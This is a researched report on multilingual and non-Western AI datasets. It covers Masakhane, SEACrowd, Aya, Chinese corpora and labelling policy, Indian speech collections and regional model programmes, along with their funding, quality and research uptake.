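Scores fell sharply in five of the seven languages, so the religious test had made most of the systems look much better than they were. The Yoruba result is odd because the Igbo system learned from almost exactly the same amount of text. Nekoto and colleagues suggest Igbo's many dialects as an explanation. But the Yoruba translations were apparently corrected by only one person, who changed very little, so leniency could also explain the difference. The two people who corrected the Hausa questionnaire agreed only moderately in their judgements.

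### From a news story to a labelled name

Masakhane's best-known dataset, MasakhaNER, is for named entity recognition, which means finding every person, place, organisation and date in a text. This helps with tasks such as search and spell-checking.

Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021) built *MasakhaNER* from news in ten languages. They describe the sources as local, but in five of the languages all the text came from the BBC, Voice of America or Germany's Deutsche Welle. International broadcasters carry a lot of foreign news, which probably helps explain why Faisal and colleagues found so few local names in the Amharic and Hausa parts.

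Native speakers then labelled the text, following a guide from an American research programme of the 1990s. The team replaced the guide's vague category for miscellaneous names with dates, because non-experts might disagree about what belonged in it. Annotators have to mark four items in one of the paper's examples, a sentence from the BBC's Pidgin service about a man named Zhang who received a turban from the Emir of Kano after 18 years in Nigeria.

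| Type | English | Hausa | Wolof | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Kano | Kano | Kanó | Kánò |
| Person | Zhang | Zhang | Zhang | Zhang |
| Date | 18 years | shekara 18 | fukki at ak juróom ñett | ọdún méjìdínlógún |
| Place | Nigeria | Najeriya | Nigeria | Nàijíríà |

A program that relied on numerals to find dates would miss this date in Wolof and Yoruba, where it is written without numerals. Amharic script has no capital letters, so a program that relied on them to find names would find none.

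The team measured how well annotators agreed using Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. All ten languages scored above 0.95, and four scored exactly 1.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the annotators had already met to settle their disagreements. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) reports kappa from before such a discussion for one language, Nigerian Pidgin, where it rose from 0.648 to 0.966 afterwards. If chance agreement were 40%, agreement would have risen from 79% to 98%. The final labels may well be good, but the high scores don't show that a new group of annotators would choose the same ones.

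The second edition covers 20 languages and has about 3.7 million words, six times as many as the first. For 11 of the languages the team couldn't find enough original news, so it used news that people had translated from English or French. More than half of the names in the new edition are African.

The first edition's annotators worked unpaid and became authors of the paper. The second edition's annotators earned $10 an hour and labelled about 200 sentences an hour. Three annotators labelled each of roughly 153,000 sentences, which comes to about 2,300 hours and $23,000, or $380 per annotator. Training, supervision and discussion cost extra. A program flagged likely mistakes, but fixing them was voluntary, and teams dealt with all the flags in only 10 of the 20 languages.

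The dataset also showed that English can be a poor choice of training language, though researchers often use it when they have no training data in the language they are studying. On isiXhosa, a model trained on English names scored 24.5 on the F1 measure, while one trained on isiZulu names scored 83.7. Both isiXhosa and isiZulu can put a lower-case prefix before the capital letter of a name, as in the word "isiXhosa". Across all 20 languages, the best training language beat English by an average of 14 points, but for Swahili the gain was less than one point.

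Masakhane's members have since made datasets for translating news, sorting it by topic and labelling parts of speech. The part-of-speech dataset follows the Universal Dependencies guidelines. Researchers have also adapted the older data for use with language models. *AfroBench* (2023), for example, gives models texts from MasakhaNER and asks them to list the names.

Several MasakhaNER 2.0 authors later led other African projects. Vukosi Marivate co-leads African Next Voices, Happy Buzaaba led the work on Lugha-Llama, and Anuoluwapo Aremu helped create the Esethu licensing framework. Some of them might have done this without Masakhane. But in an early Masakhane survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, so it probably made such projects easier to start.

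### SEACrowd's catalogue

SEACrowd began by gathering existing datasets in Southeast Asian languages. Researchers had made many, but the datasets were scattered across websites, often badly documented and in different formats. Only 38% were on Hugging Face, according to Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) in *SEACrowd*.

Volunteers filled in a form for each dataset, with details such as its language, task, licence, web address and method of checking labels. Organisers then verified the forms by hand. For 399 of the 498 datasets, the group wrote a short program that loads the files and converts them to one of 20 standard formats. It also persuaded the owners of three private datasets to release them.

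A researcher can now load sentiment data in 22 languages without writing new software for each source. The catalogue also makes the region more visible in studies of where data comes from. Longpre and colleagues used it to find text datasets for their audit, so Asia's share in their figures depends partly on the volunteers who compiled it.

The catalogue covers 980 of the region's 1,308 languages. But more than 700 of them have only one or two datasets, typically word lists or unlabelled text, and only 23 have 20 or more. About 90% of the region's languages have neither speech recordings nor captioned images.

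The datasets also vary in quality. People had checked all the labels in about 62% of them, but only 6% came with detailed measures of quality, such as agreement between annotators. Lovenia and colleagues examined 259 parts of the collection for local content. About 70% had little cultural relevance, often because they were machine translations from English. Only about 10% came from projects that had set out to represent local culture.

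SEACrowd's members then began making new data to fill the gaps their catalogue had revealed. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia et al., 2025) describes SEA-VL, a collection of about 1.28 million images related to Southeast Asian cultures. Volunteers contributed some of the images, but most came from the web, where collecting them was faster and cheaper.

SEACrowd's funding differs from Masakhane's. Its main paper acknowledges support from Singapore's National Research Foundation and two Hong Kong fellowship programmes. It also lists a university in the Philippines and a British research agency, which supported one of the authors. Cohere paid for the use of one of its models in the tests.

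### BigScience and Aya

Hugging Face organised BigScience, a research workshop that ran for about a year in 2021 and 2022. More than 1,000 researchers built the ROOTS corpus and used it to train BLOOM, then one of the largest language models that anyone could download. French research agencies provided about €3 million worth of computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2022) reports that 62% of the text came from sources that BigScience members selected and documented, some of them in online sessions with Masakhane and other regional groups. The rest came from Common Crawl.

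Even so, the corpus has much the same imbalance as the web. English makes up about 30% of it. Twenty languages of the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu, together make up about 0.03%. This is roughly half a gigabyte, mostly in Swahili. Members could choose among existing texts, but the project didn't pay people to write or record more.

For Aya, Cohere's research arm built a website and recruited about 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries to write instructions with suitable answers, such as a request for a recipe followed by the recipe. Developers use these examples to teach language models to respond to users. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the volunteers wrote or edited 204,000 examples in 65 languages, an average of about 3,100 per language.

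Cohere's team also produced a larger collection of 513 million examples in 114 languages by translating existing datasets and reformatting others as instructions. The volunteers' own work makes up only about 0.04% of it.

Lovenia and colleagues tested Cohere's Aya-101 and 17 other language models in Southeast Asian languages. Aya-101 did best on tasks that required understanding a text, and its scores varied least between languages. But when the models had to write answers, only 8% of Aya-101's sentences looked like natural writing rather than translation, the lowest share of any model tested. SEA-LION, from Singapore, had the highest share, at 59%. These percentages are rough because the program that judged the sentences was right only 79% of the time. Machine-translated training data is a likely reason for Aya-101's low score, though the test didn't examine causes.

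### Who does the work and who gets the credit

All four groups relied heavily on unpaid work, and many members received academic credit in return. Masakhane's early paper lists the symbol ∀, meaning "for all", as its first author to represent the whole community. SEACrowd's paper has 61 authors, 22 of them marked as major contributors, and acknowledges another 23 people by name. Credit was less common in Aya, whose paper has 33 authors for about 3,000 volunteers.

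Credit appeals mainly to people already close to research, so it affects which languages these projects cover. Adelani and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of 20 languages depended partly on finding volunteers in African AI groups. A language with a million speakers could easily be left out if none of them are computer scientists.

Many members also work abroad. MasakhaNER 2.0 lists 25 institutions apart from Masakhane itself, only seven of them in Africa. David Adelani, the Nigerian researcher who led both editions, was at Saarland University in Germany for the first and also had a post in London by the second. In SEACrowd, 14 of the 34 institutions are in Southeast Asia.

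Under Koch and colleagues' last-author rule, the first edition of MasakhaNER would count as African and the second as German, although largely the same community made both. SEACrowd's last author lists affiliations with an Indonesian research group, a university in Hong Kong and Cohere.

These groups also share leading researchers. Sebastian Ruder, for example, is an author of both MasakhaNER papers and of the SEACrowd and Aya papers. He worked for Google's AI laboratories during the MasakhaNER papers and for Cohere during the others. Shared researchers pass on useful methods, but they also make the projects less independent of each other than their four names suggest.

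Maintenance is harder to reward than new work. SEACrowd's data-loading programs can stop working when a source moves its files, and repairing them rarely leads to a new paper. Properly funded projects also have this problem. The Lacuna Fund, which paid for MasakhaNER 2.0, supported datasets in many poorer countries. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, says that Masakhane has been working with the fund to locate those datasets and keep them accessible.

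### LINGUA Africa's grants

The Masakhane community's foundation set up the Masakhane African Languages Hub, directed by Chenai Chair, to fund and coordinate work on more than 50 languages. Unlike the early Masakhane, the hub has staff to manage grants and finances. In January 2026 it invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages, with support from Google's charitable arm, the British foreign ministry, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Gates Foundation, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

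A second call, LINGUA Africa, followed in May with the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and Microsoft. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggests these maximum amounts:

| Type of project | Cash | Cloud computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developing models or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Using language technology in a field such as health or farming | $250,000 | $400,000 |

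Grants for creating data have the lowest limits, although the work requires a lot of paid human labor. At the $244 an hour estimated for African Next Voices, $50,000 would pay for about 205 hours of speech, less than half the minimum the Kenyan team wanted for each language. Larger grants for applications can include some data collection, and the call allows exceptions to the limits.

LINGUA Africa received more than 800 grant applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). About 3% of the applications, 26 in all, succeeded. The organisers announced the winners in August at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos.

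Microsoft's *Announcing LINGUA Africa Open Call Awardees* lists 21 of its 26 organisations in African countries, three in the United States, and one each in France and the United Arab Emirates. Some projects cover languages that large companies are unlikely to serve soon. Injibara University in Ethiopia is collecting text and speech in Awngi for primary schools, and Arusha Technical College is building a dataset of Tanzanian Sign Language. But five projects include Swahili, which already has far more data than most African languages.

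It is unclear how much money the winners will share. Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ 'LINGUA Africa Open Call' Initiative*, puts the total at more than $1 million, which would average at least $38,000 per project. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* quotes a description of the initiative as "multi-million pound". Counting the computing credits may explain some of the difference.

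The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* lists "Compute Only" as one of two forms of support. Credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services can help a team train a speech recogniser, but they can't pay the people who record speech for it. They also encourage the team to build its systems on the funders' platforms.

Every project must release openly licensed resources. Applicants outside Africa need a meaningful African partner "where relevant". The call is open to organisations, including universities, charities and start-ups, so an unaffiliated student who could have joined Masakhane in 2019 would have to find an organisation to apply with.

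The partners also describe their roles differently. The Masakhane African Languages Hub says it leads LINGUA Africa, while Microsoft thanks Masakhane for its "collaboration and support" in choosing the projects. Whichever organisation has the final say over grants can favour some languages and uses over others.

### Dependence on Western money

Google has supported Masakhane's work at every stage. Its cloud business gave a grant for the early translation systems, and its charitable arm helped pay for MasakhaNER 2.0 through the Lacuna Fund and now supports the hub. Most of the other funders are also Western. Cheney reports that a group of development donors announced their $10 million for African languages around the time of the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

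Chair is openly sceptical of this interest, though some of these funders support her organisation. She recalls that before the pandemic, people laughed at proposals for African-language AI because they thought the continent should concentrate on internet access. Now that companies see a market there, she advises people to "follow the money". She also warns that better speech and text systems could help governments monitor people in their own languages.

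Chair is also concerned about consent. She describes communities where young people want to digitise their language but older relatives refuse. The hub holds that a refusal must stand, but Chair says she doesn't know who has the right to speak for a language when its speakers disagree. A funder that wants a fixed number of languages by a deadline gives project teams a reason to keep asking after a refusal.

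The pressure is likely to grow. In September 2026, a coalition of 60 companies, governments and other organisations set a goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language within five years (Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026)). The coalition's founding members include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation (ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026)).

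### Does a consortium run from the West count as an alternative?

If an alternative means data with different contents, Aya counts. Its volunteers wrote examples in dozens of languages that had few or none, and anyone can download them. Western hosts can also provide resources that are scarce elsewhere. Few African universities could have offered computing on the scale of Jean Zay, the French supercomputer. A rule that excluded every project with Western money or members in the West would also exclude Masakhane and much of the best data on African languages.

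If building an alternative means controlling what gets built, these projects mostly fell short. Cohere designed the website, decided what the examples should look like and chose when to stop. It also sells language models, so it had a commercial use for what the volunteers wrote. A contributor in Lagos can copy the finished dataset but can't make Cohere collect more Yoruba. BigScience gave its members a larger say, but they lost their shared computing when the workshop ended.

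Control seems the better test of an institution, because datasets become outdated and someone has to decide what to build next. Masakhane has partial control. It has its own foundation, an African director and a process for choosing projects, but it can't carry out many of its plans without money from a Western donor.

SEACrowd comes closer, since much of its support came from Singapore's government. But Singapore is a rich country, and it has paid for work on its neighbours' languages as well as its own. Masakhane has no similar public funder in Africa. South Africa's national centre for digital language resources, SADiLaR, took part in MasakhaNER 2.0, but it is mainly responsible for South Africa's languages.

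## What have national programmes in China, India and elsewhere built?

China and India have built much larger datasets than the volunteer networks in Africa and Southeast Asia. Chinese laboratories have mostly collected text in one language, while Indian laboratories have recorded speech in more than a hundred languages. Programmes in Latin America, Singapore and the Gulf have relied more on English data or American models.

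### Chinese text

The Beijing Academy of AI, a government-supported research institute, released part of its WuDao corpus in 2021. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Skywork each published a large corpus in 2023. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much spam and similar text these corpora contain, and compared them with the Chinese parts of several Western collections.

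| Corpus | Maker | Year | Public size | Unwanted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WuDao 2.0 Base | Beijing Academy of AI | 2021 | 200 GB | 0.50% |
| WanJuan 1.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2023 | More than 1 TB | 0.75% |
| SkyPile | Skywork | 2023 | 620 GB | 0.61% |
| ChineseWebText | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2023 | 1.42 TB | 2.35% |
| MAP-CC (web part) | M-A-P, a research group | 2024 | 1.41 TB | 0.69% |
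| CCI3-HQ | Beijing Academy of AI | 2024 | 518 GB | 0.55% |
| mC4 | Google | 2021 | 71 GB | 25.41% |
| OSCAR | French and German institutions | 2023 | 1.4 TB | 83.38% |
| CulturaX | University of Oregon and partners | 2024 | 641 GB | 3.36% |
| HPLT 3.0 | European consortium | 2025 | 5.40 TB | 4.95% |

HPLT 3.0, a European dataset, has the most Chinese text of any collection in the table, with nearly three trillion tokens. SkyPile has 150 billion and the whole of MAP-CC has about 800 billion.

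To find the spam, the team trained a tokenizer, software that splits text into units called tokens, on a sample of each corpus. A tokenizer merges characters that often appear together, so a phrase that spam sites repeat thousands of times becomes a single token. The team searched the web for the tokens with three or more Chinese characters. A language model then used the search results to sort these tokens into normal text and five unwanted groups: pornography, gambling, gaming, video sites and gibberish.

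The last column gives the unwanted share of these long tokens. It probably overstates the amount of bad text, because repeated phrases are the most likely to become long tokens. The groups are also broad enough that the name of a popular game, *Honor of Kings*, counts as unwanted.

The raw Chinese web is much worse than most of these corpora. Almost 80% of the long Chinese tokens in Common Crawl's February 2026 crawl were unwanted, up from 38% a year earlier. The audit covers one crawl a year, so part of that increase may come from which sites the crawler happened to visit. Common Crawl also contains much less Chinese than English, about 5% compared with 45%.

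Unwanted tokens make up less than 1% of the long tokens in five of the six Chinese-made corpora, and 0.50% in the most strictly filtered version of the sixth, ChineseWebText. The share is at least 3% in every Western collection in the table. OSCAR was meant as raw material, so its figure isn't a fair comparison. But Google cleaned mC4, using rules extended from an English corpus, and a quarter of its long tokens are still unwanted. Knowing the language seems to help, though the Chinese teams were also able to concentrate on one or two languages instead of a hundred.

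### How much of it is English?

The Beijing Academy's next release was mostly English. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 35 terabytes, of which 22.5 come from Nemotron-CC, an English corpus that the American company NVIDIA made from Common Crawl. Another 5.2 terabytes are Chinese web text, which the team took from existing open Chinese datasets and the Chinese sections of multilingual ones.

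The team also used an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to help judge the Chinese text. Models from Alibaba and DeepSeek graded 460,000 examples for quality, and the team trained small classifiers to imitate those grades. It then tested the classifiers on another 40,000 examples that GPT-4o had graded.

The team used a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to produce all its machine-written material. The model split documents into sections, summarised each one, and turned the summaries into a question and a chain of reasoning. This produced more than 400 billion tokens. A team in Jakarta or Nairobi would probably have to use an American or Chinese company's model to do the same.

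Chinese researchers have also written their own benchmarks. Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities released C-Eval with a British partner in 2023. It has nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. CMMLU, from the same year, includes topics such as Chinese driving rules. Both follow the format of MMLU, the American test that developers often translate.

Liu and colleagues averaged scores from both of these, MMLU and seven other English benchmarks, so English tests dominated the result. A small model trained on 10 billion tokens of CCI4.0 scored about as well as one trained on 30 billion tokens from the best part of Nemotron-CC. But the second model was trained only on English and was also scored on the Chinese tests, so the comparison is weaker evidence of data quality than it seems.

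*OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025), a joint project of a company and Tsinghua University, still described good Chinese training data as scarce. Its four datasets add "chinese" to the names of English datasets from Hugging Face. Two are named after Fineweb-edu, one after Cosmopedia and one after Smoltalk.

Some of this reliance on English is a choice. Much scientific writing and programming documentation is in English, so a Chinese developer would probably want English data even if Chinese text were plentiful. But some of the reliance results from the benchmarks, because a laboratory that chooses data by its average score on mostly English tests will tend to favour data that helps with English.

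### Labelling cities and data standards

The Chinese government has concentrated on labelling and on data from industry. In a plan dated December 2024, the National Development and Reform Commission (2025), which is China's economic planning agency, and three other bodies set a target for the labelling industry to grow by more than 20% a year until 2027. The plan offers labelling companies tax breaks, investment funds and vouchers for computing power, and encourages government departments to buy labelling services.

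Seven pilot cities in China, including Chengdu and Hefei, employed about 140,000 people in data labelling by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). In August the government announced pilots in 32 more cities (MLex, *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities*, 2026). Unlike the contractors' staff in Nairobi, these workers mostly serve the domestic market, so the labelled data and the experience of designing it are more likely to stay in China.

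*Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) cites official figures of more than 35,000 "high-quality" datasets and 400 petabytes in June 2025. By August 2026 there were more than 126,000 datasets and 1,815 petabytes, according to GDN Online (2026). A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, so the later total is about 52,000 times the size of CCI4.0. Most of it can't be text and is presumably video, medical scans and readings from machines.

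These totals are hard to compare with counts of public datasets. Official standards classify data from an organisation's internal systems as highly sensitive, so outsiders will probably never see much of it. The number of datasets also more than tripled in 14 months, which suggests that some agencies and companies were registering data they already had.

The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) treats data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, especially for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The final version, from June 2026, covers 19 sectors, including healthcare, farming and policing.

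The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) describes another part of the programme, a network of official exchanges where organisations buy and sell data. The exchanges handled or registered under 5% of data sales in 2021 and around 20% in 2024. Private companies have been reluctant to take part, and in 2023 government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold on the oldest exchange, in Guiyang. The commission advises the US Congress and sees Chinese data policy as part of a contest with the United States, but its evidence shows the programme's weakness as well as its scale.

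China had advantages that few countries share. People who speak Mandarin, Cantonese or Shanghainese mostly write in the same standard language, so one corpus can serve nearly the whole country. Companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent have hundreds of millions of users, who generate data and pay for products built on it. Baidu alone has labelling centres that employ thousands of people. Chinese institutions helped to make three-quarters of the datasets about China that Nwatu and colleagues studied, which is unsurprising given how many local makers there are.

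### Censorship and state media

China's official definition of a high-quality dataset is partly political. Hoffman reports that it lists a "correct" viewpoint as one of five qualities, and that the standards forbid content that violates "socialist core values". Data exchanges must give data to the security services on demand.

Liu and colleagues describe a filter that removed passages containing words on a sensitive-word list. Such a list can include words related to pornography and abuse as well as politics, so the filter alone doesn't prove political censorship. They also converted all the text to simplified characters, which removes a visible difference between writing from mainland China and from Taiwan or Hong Kong.

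The evidence about the effect of state media is better. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared Chinese documents in CulturaX with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

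The team then gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Such text can therefore change a model's answers, but it made up a much larger share of this extra training than it does of an ordinary corpus.

In a separate test of commercial models, nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation.

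CulturaX contains text from state media even though it is an American-led dataset. If a government controls most of what people publish in a language, anyone who collects text in that language will also collect the government's view. A local dataset maker who must follow the government's standards has even less freedom to correct for this.

### India's speech recordings

India's constitution lists 22 scheduled languages, many of which have little text online. Indian laboratories have therefore put much of their effort into speech.

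AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, runs one of the largest speech collections. *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) reported 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts, covering all 22 of India's scheduled languages. By 2026 the collection had grown to about 23,700 hours from 51,000 people.

The project employed 1,893 people, including translators, local organisers and transcribers. Before recording, they prepared 2,500 questions, 46,600 prompts and thousands of role-plays, such as calling a taxi company. Each language had quotas for speakers' age, education and occupation, including a requirement that at least 15% have no schooling. The project recorded some speech over ordinary phone lines because many poorer Indians don't own a smartphone. Staff listened to every recording.

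For some of the prompts, the team took 9,000 English requests from MASSIVE, an Amazon dataset for voice assistants, and had people translate them into everyday speech and replace Western places, brands and food with Indian ones. The team also had 9,000 English Wikipedia sentences translated for speakers to read aloud.

Transcription was slower than recording. In 2024 only 1,639 hours had transcripts, against a goal of about 20,000, and the median was 73 hours per language. Coverage can also be uneven. *IndicVoices-R* (2024) reuses the recordings to train text-to-speech systems, and was the first open dataset of this kind for nine languages. It has 172 hours of Bodo, which has fewer than two million speakers, but only nine hours of Gujarati, which has more than 50 million.

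*VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a newer project, selected districts first and then recorded the languages people spoke there. It collected 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 people in 165 districts, covering 105 languages. Local coordinators showed each person photographs, many taken in the same district, and asked them to say whatever came to mind in the language they use at home. This allowed people who can't read to take part, as well as speakers of languages that are rarely written.

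No one could contribute more than 15 minutes of speech, so the project needed at least 800 speakers per district. People from the speakers' own districts transcribed 2,043 hours, about 6.5% of the total. Transcribed speech averages under 20 hours per language, and most languages must have less because a few large ones dominate.

The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore led the VAANI speech dataset, working with Google DeepMind and a technology park on the institute's campus. Commercial contractors recruited the speakers, and anyone can download the dataset from Hugging Face under a CC BY licence. Longpre and colleagues credited datasets to the countries where each contributing institution has its headquarters, a method that would make VAANI partly American.

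### Bhashini and AIKosh

The Indian government's main language programme, Bhashini, supports this kind of research and turns the results into public services. *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), a reply from India's Ministry of Education to a member of parliament, lists more than 70 research partners, over 350 models and 246 million sentences paired with translations. The government's Press Information Bureau reports that Bhashini offers voice services in 22 languages and text services in 36, and that its models have run more than four billion times. That count includes every translated sentence or transcribed phrase, so the number of users could be far smaller.

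Large text corpora are harder to build for Indian languages. AI4Bharat's Sangraha corpus, from 2024, has about 251 billion tokens in 22 languages, but roughly 162 billion of them come from machine-translating English text and converting the results into Latin script.

AIKosh is a separate government website where only institutions can contribute datasets and models. It opened in March 2025 with about 300 datasets and had 13,970 by August 2026, according to Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*. Datasets and models together had been downloaded 55,706 times, an average of at most four downloads per dataset. Sachdeva recommends a dedicated team to check quality.

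The five-year IndiaAI Mission allocates far more money to computing than to datasets. Its budget is ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar (a crore is ten million). Computing gets 44% of that and the datasets platform 1.9%, or about $22 million. BharatGen, a project to build models for the 22 scheduled languages, received ₹988.6 crore, nearly five times the platform's budget (The Tribune's *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs. 988.6 Crore Under IndiaAI Mission*). Bhashini is funded separately, so the true share for data is higher than 1.9%.

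Programmes built around an official list of languages tend to leave out people who speak other languages. India's 2011 census recognised 121 languages with more than 10,000 speakers, and 99 of them are not among the 22 scheduled in the constitution. Pulikodan and colleagues compared 20 earlier collections of Indian speech, and none covered more than 23 languages.

The gap looks small in the census figures, because about 97% of Indians have a scheduled language as their mother tongue. But the census counts some 50 million Bhojpuri speakers as Hindi speakers, while VAANI treats Bhojpuri as a separate language. In the parliamentary exchange, the member had asked about Bishnupriya Manipuri, an unscheduled language of Assam. The ministry's reply described resources for Assamese and work on Bengali but did not mention Bishnupriya Manipuri.

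China's large public corpora have a similar gap. CCI4.0 contains only Chinese and English, so it has no text for developers working in Tibetan or Uyghur.

### Latin America, Singapore and the Gulf

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads Latam-GPT, with more than 30 partner institutions across Latin America. They gathered over eight terabytes of text from many countries, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. In a 2025 count of documents by country, Brazil supplied about a quarter, Mexico about a seventh and Spain about an eighth, so the corpus is much more Latin American than a typical Spanish-language corpus.

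The centre launched the first model in February 2026 with a budget of about $550,000, mostly from a regional development bank and the centre's own funds. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, so the team further trained one of Meta's Llama models.

Singapore had more money but less text to train on. In 2023 its government announced S$70 million (about $52 million) for a national programme to develop language models, including SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The first SEA-LION models were trained on about a trillion tokens, but only around 13% were in Southeast Asian languages, and 58% came from a single English corpus, RefinedWeb. Later versions were built on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Even so, SEA-LION's writing looked the most natural of the models that SEACrowd tested.

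The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi built RefinedWeb from Common Crawl for its Falcon models. It is one of the Gulf's most widely used datasets, and it is in English. The Emirati model Jais, from 2023, learned from 116 billion tokens of Arabic and 279 billion of English and computer code. The United Arab Emirates could afford the computers, and Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet the developers still needed English to reach the amount of text they wanted.

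### What a smaller country lacks

| | China | India | Latam-GPT | SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion | About 660 million in the region | About 6 million in Singapore |
| Main languages | One written standard | 22 scheduled | Spanish and Portuguese | 11 in the first models |
| Public money | Many separate schemes | $1.15 billion for AI, $22 million of it for the datasets platform | About $550,000 | About $52 million for the wider programme |
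| Money per person | – | 82 cents, of which 1.6 cents for the platform | Less than a tenth of a cent | Nearly $9 |
| Existing digital text | Plentiful, but full of spam | Scarce for most languages | Plentiful | From plentiful (Vietnamese) to scarce (Lao) |

The budgets cover different things, so the per-person figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that money and text can partly substitute for each other. Latam-GPT had little money and two well-documented languages, while Singapore spent heavily to serve several languages that have much less text.

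A country of 20 million people whose language is spoken nowhere else may have neither, but it could still afford a speech dataset. At the rate estimated earlier for the Kenyan project, 500 hours would cost about $540,000, or less than three cents per speaker. IndicVoices needed an average of 86 staff per language, which such a country could also provide.

Chinese text makes up about 90 times as large a share of Common Crawl as text in all African languages combined, although Africa has slightly more people than China. Paying people to write as much text as there is in SkyPile, one of the smaller Chinese corpora, would cost $600 million at the Kenyan rate of about $4,000 per million tokens. For a language with 20 million speakers, that is $30 per speaker.

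Such a country would also lack large technology companies that produce data and buy labels, and a strong local language model to write or grade examples. It may have few universities to train the staff, and Nwatu and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.65) between universities and datasets.

Countries that share a language can pool their text. Chile has only about 20 million people, but it could lead Latam-GPT because some 20 other countries have Spanish text to contribute. A country with its own language can't do this, but it can borrow methods. Javed and colleagues offer AI4Bharat's tools, question lists and transcription guidelines as a starter kit for collecting speech in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America.

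## Do researchers use datasets made outside the West?

Researchers do use datasets made outside the West, but mostly to study the regions those datasets cover. Leading American laboratories report few or no scores on such datasets when they release a model.

### Why researchers keep choosing the same datasets

A researcher with a new method for recognising objects has to show that it beats older methods, which already have published scores on ImageNet and COCO. A new set of photographs from Lagos has no such scores, so the researcher would have to find the older programs and run them all on the new photographs.

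Established datasets are also easier to use. Koch and colleagues point out that ready-made software lets researchers test a program on them with very little effort. New datasets often come in unfamiliar formats, which is why SEACrowd's volunteers wrote their loading programs.

Reviewers' expectations add to the pressure. Koch told AIhub that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one so that others take the paper seriously. Other researchers never hear of the better dataset because nobody is using it.

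Each use therefore makes the next one more likely. As a simple illustration, suppose the chance that a new paper uses dataset $i$ depends on its past uses, $u_i$, and its suitability, $s_i$:

$$P(\text{next paper uses } i) = \frac{s_i u_i}{\sum_j s_j u_j}$$

In a simple model, researchers choose a dataset with probability proportional to its past uses multiplied by its suitability. If an old dataset has 90 uses and an equally suitable new one has 10, the next paper has a 10% chance of using the new one. If the new dataset is twice as suitable, its chance is still only 20/110, or 18%. Researchers don't choose by formula, but the example shows how a worse dataset can stay ahead for years.

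Koch and colleagues call this a "Matthew effect", after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew where those who have plenty receive more. They think the institutions behind successful benchmarks gain standing in the same way. This is their interpretation of the pattern, since they didn't study how individual researchers choose datasets.

### Concentration within research tasks

Across machine learning as a whole, twelve institutions made the datasets that account for half of all uses. Koch and colleagues also examined 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient of dataset use for each. By 2020 the median was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have a coefficient of about 0.60 if they received 56, 22, 11, 7 and 4 percent of uses.

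Concentration was also increasing. A statistical model that adjusted for each task's size and age predicted a rise of 0.113 in the coefficient from 2015 to 2020. The estimated change was smaller in language research, where both its size and direction depended on how the team set up the model.

Many papers used datasets that researchers had made for a different task. The table gives the median across tasks.

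| | All tasks | Computer vision | General methods | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using a dataset from another task | 57.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 27.4% |
| Datasets made for the task itself | 62.5% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 76.0% |

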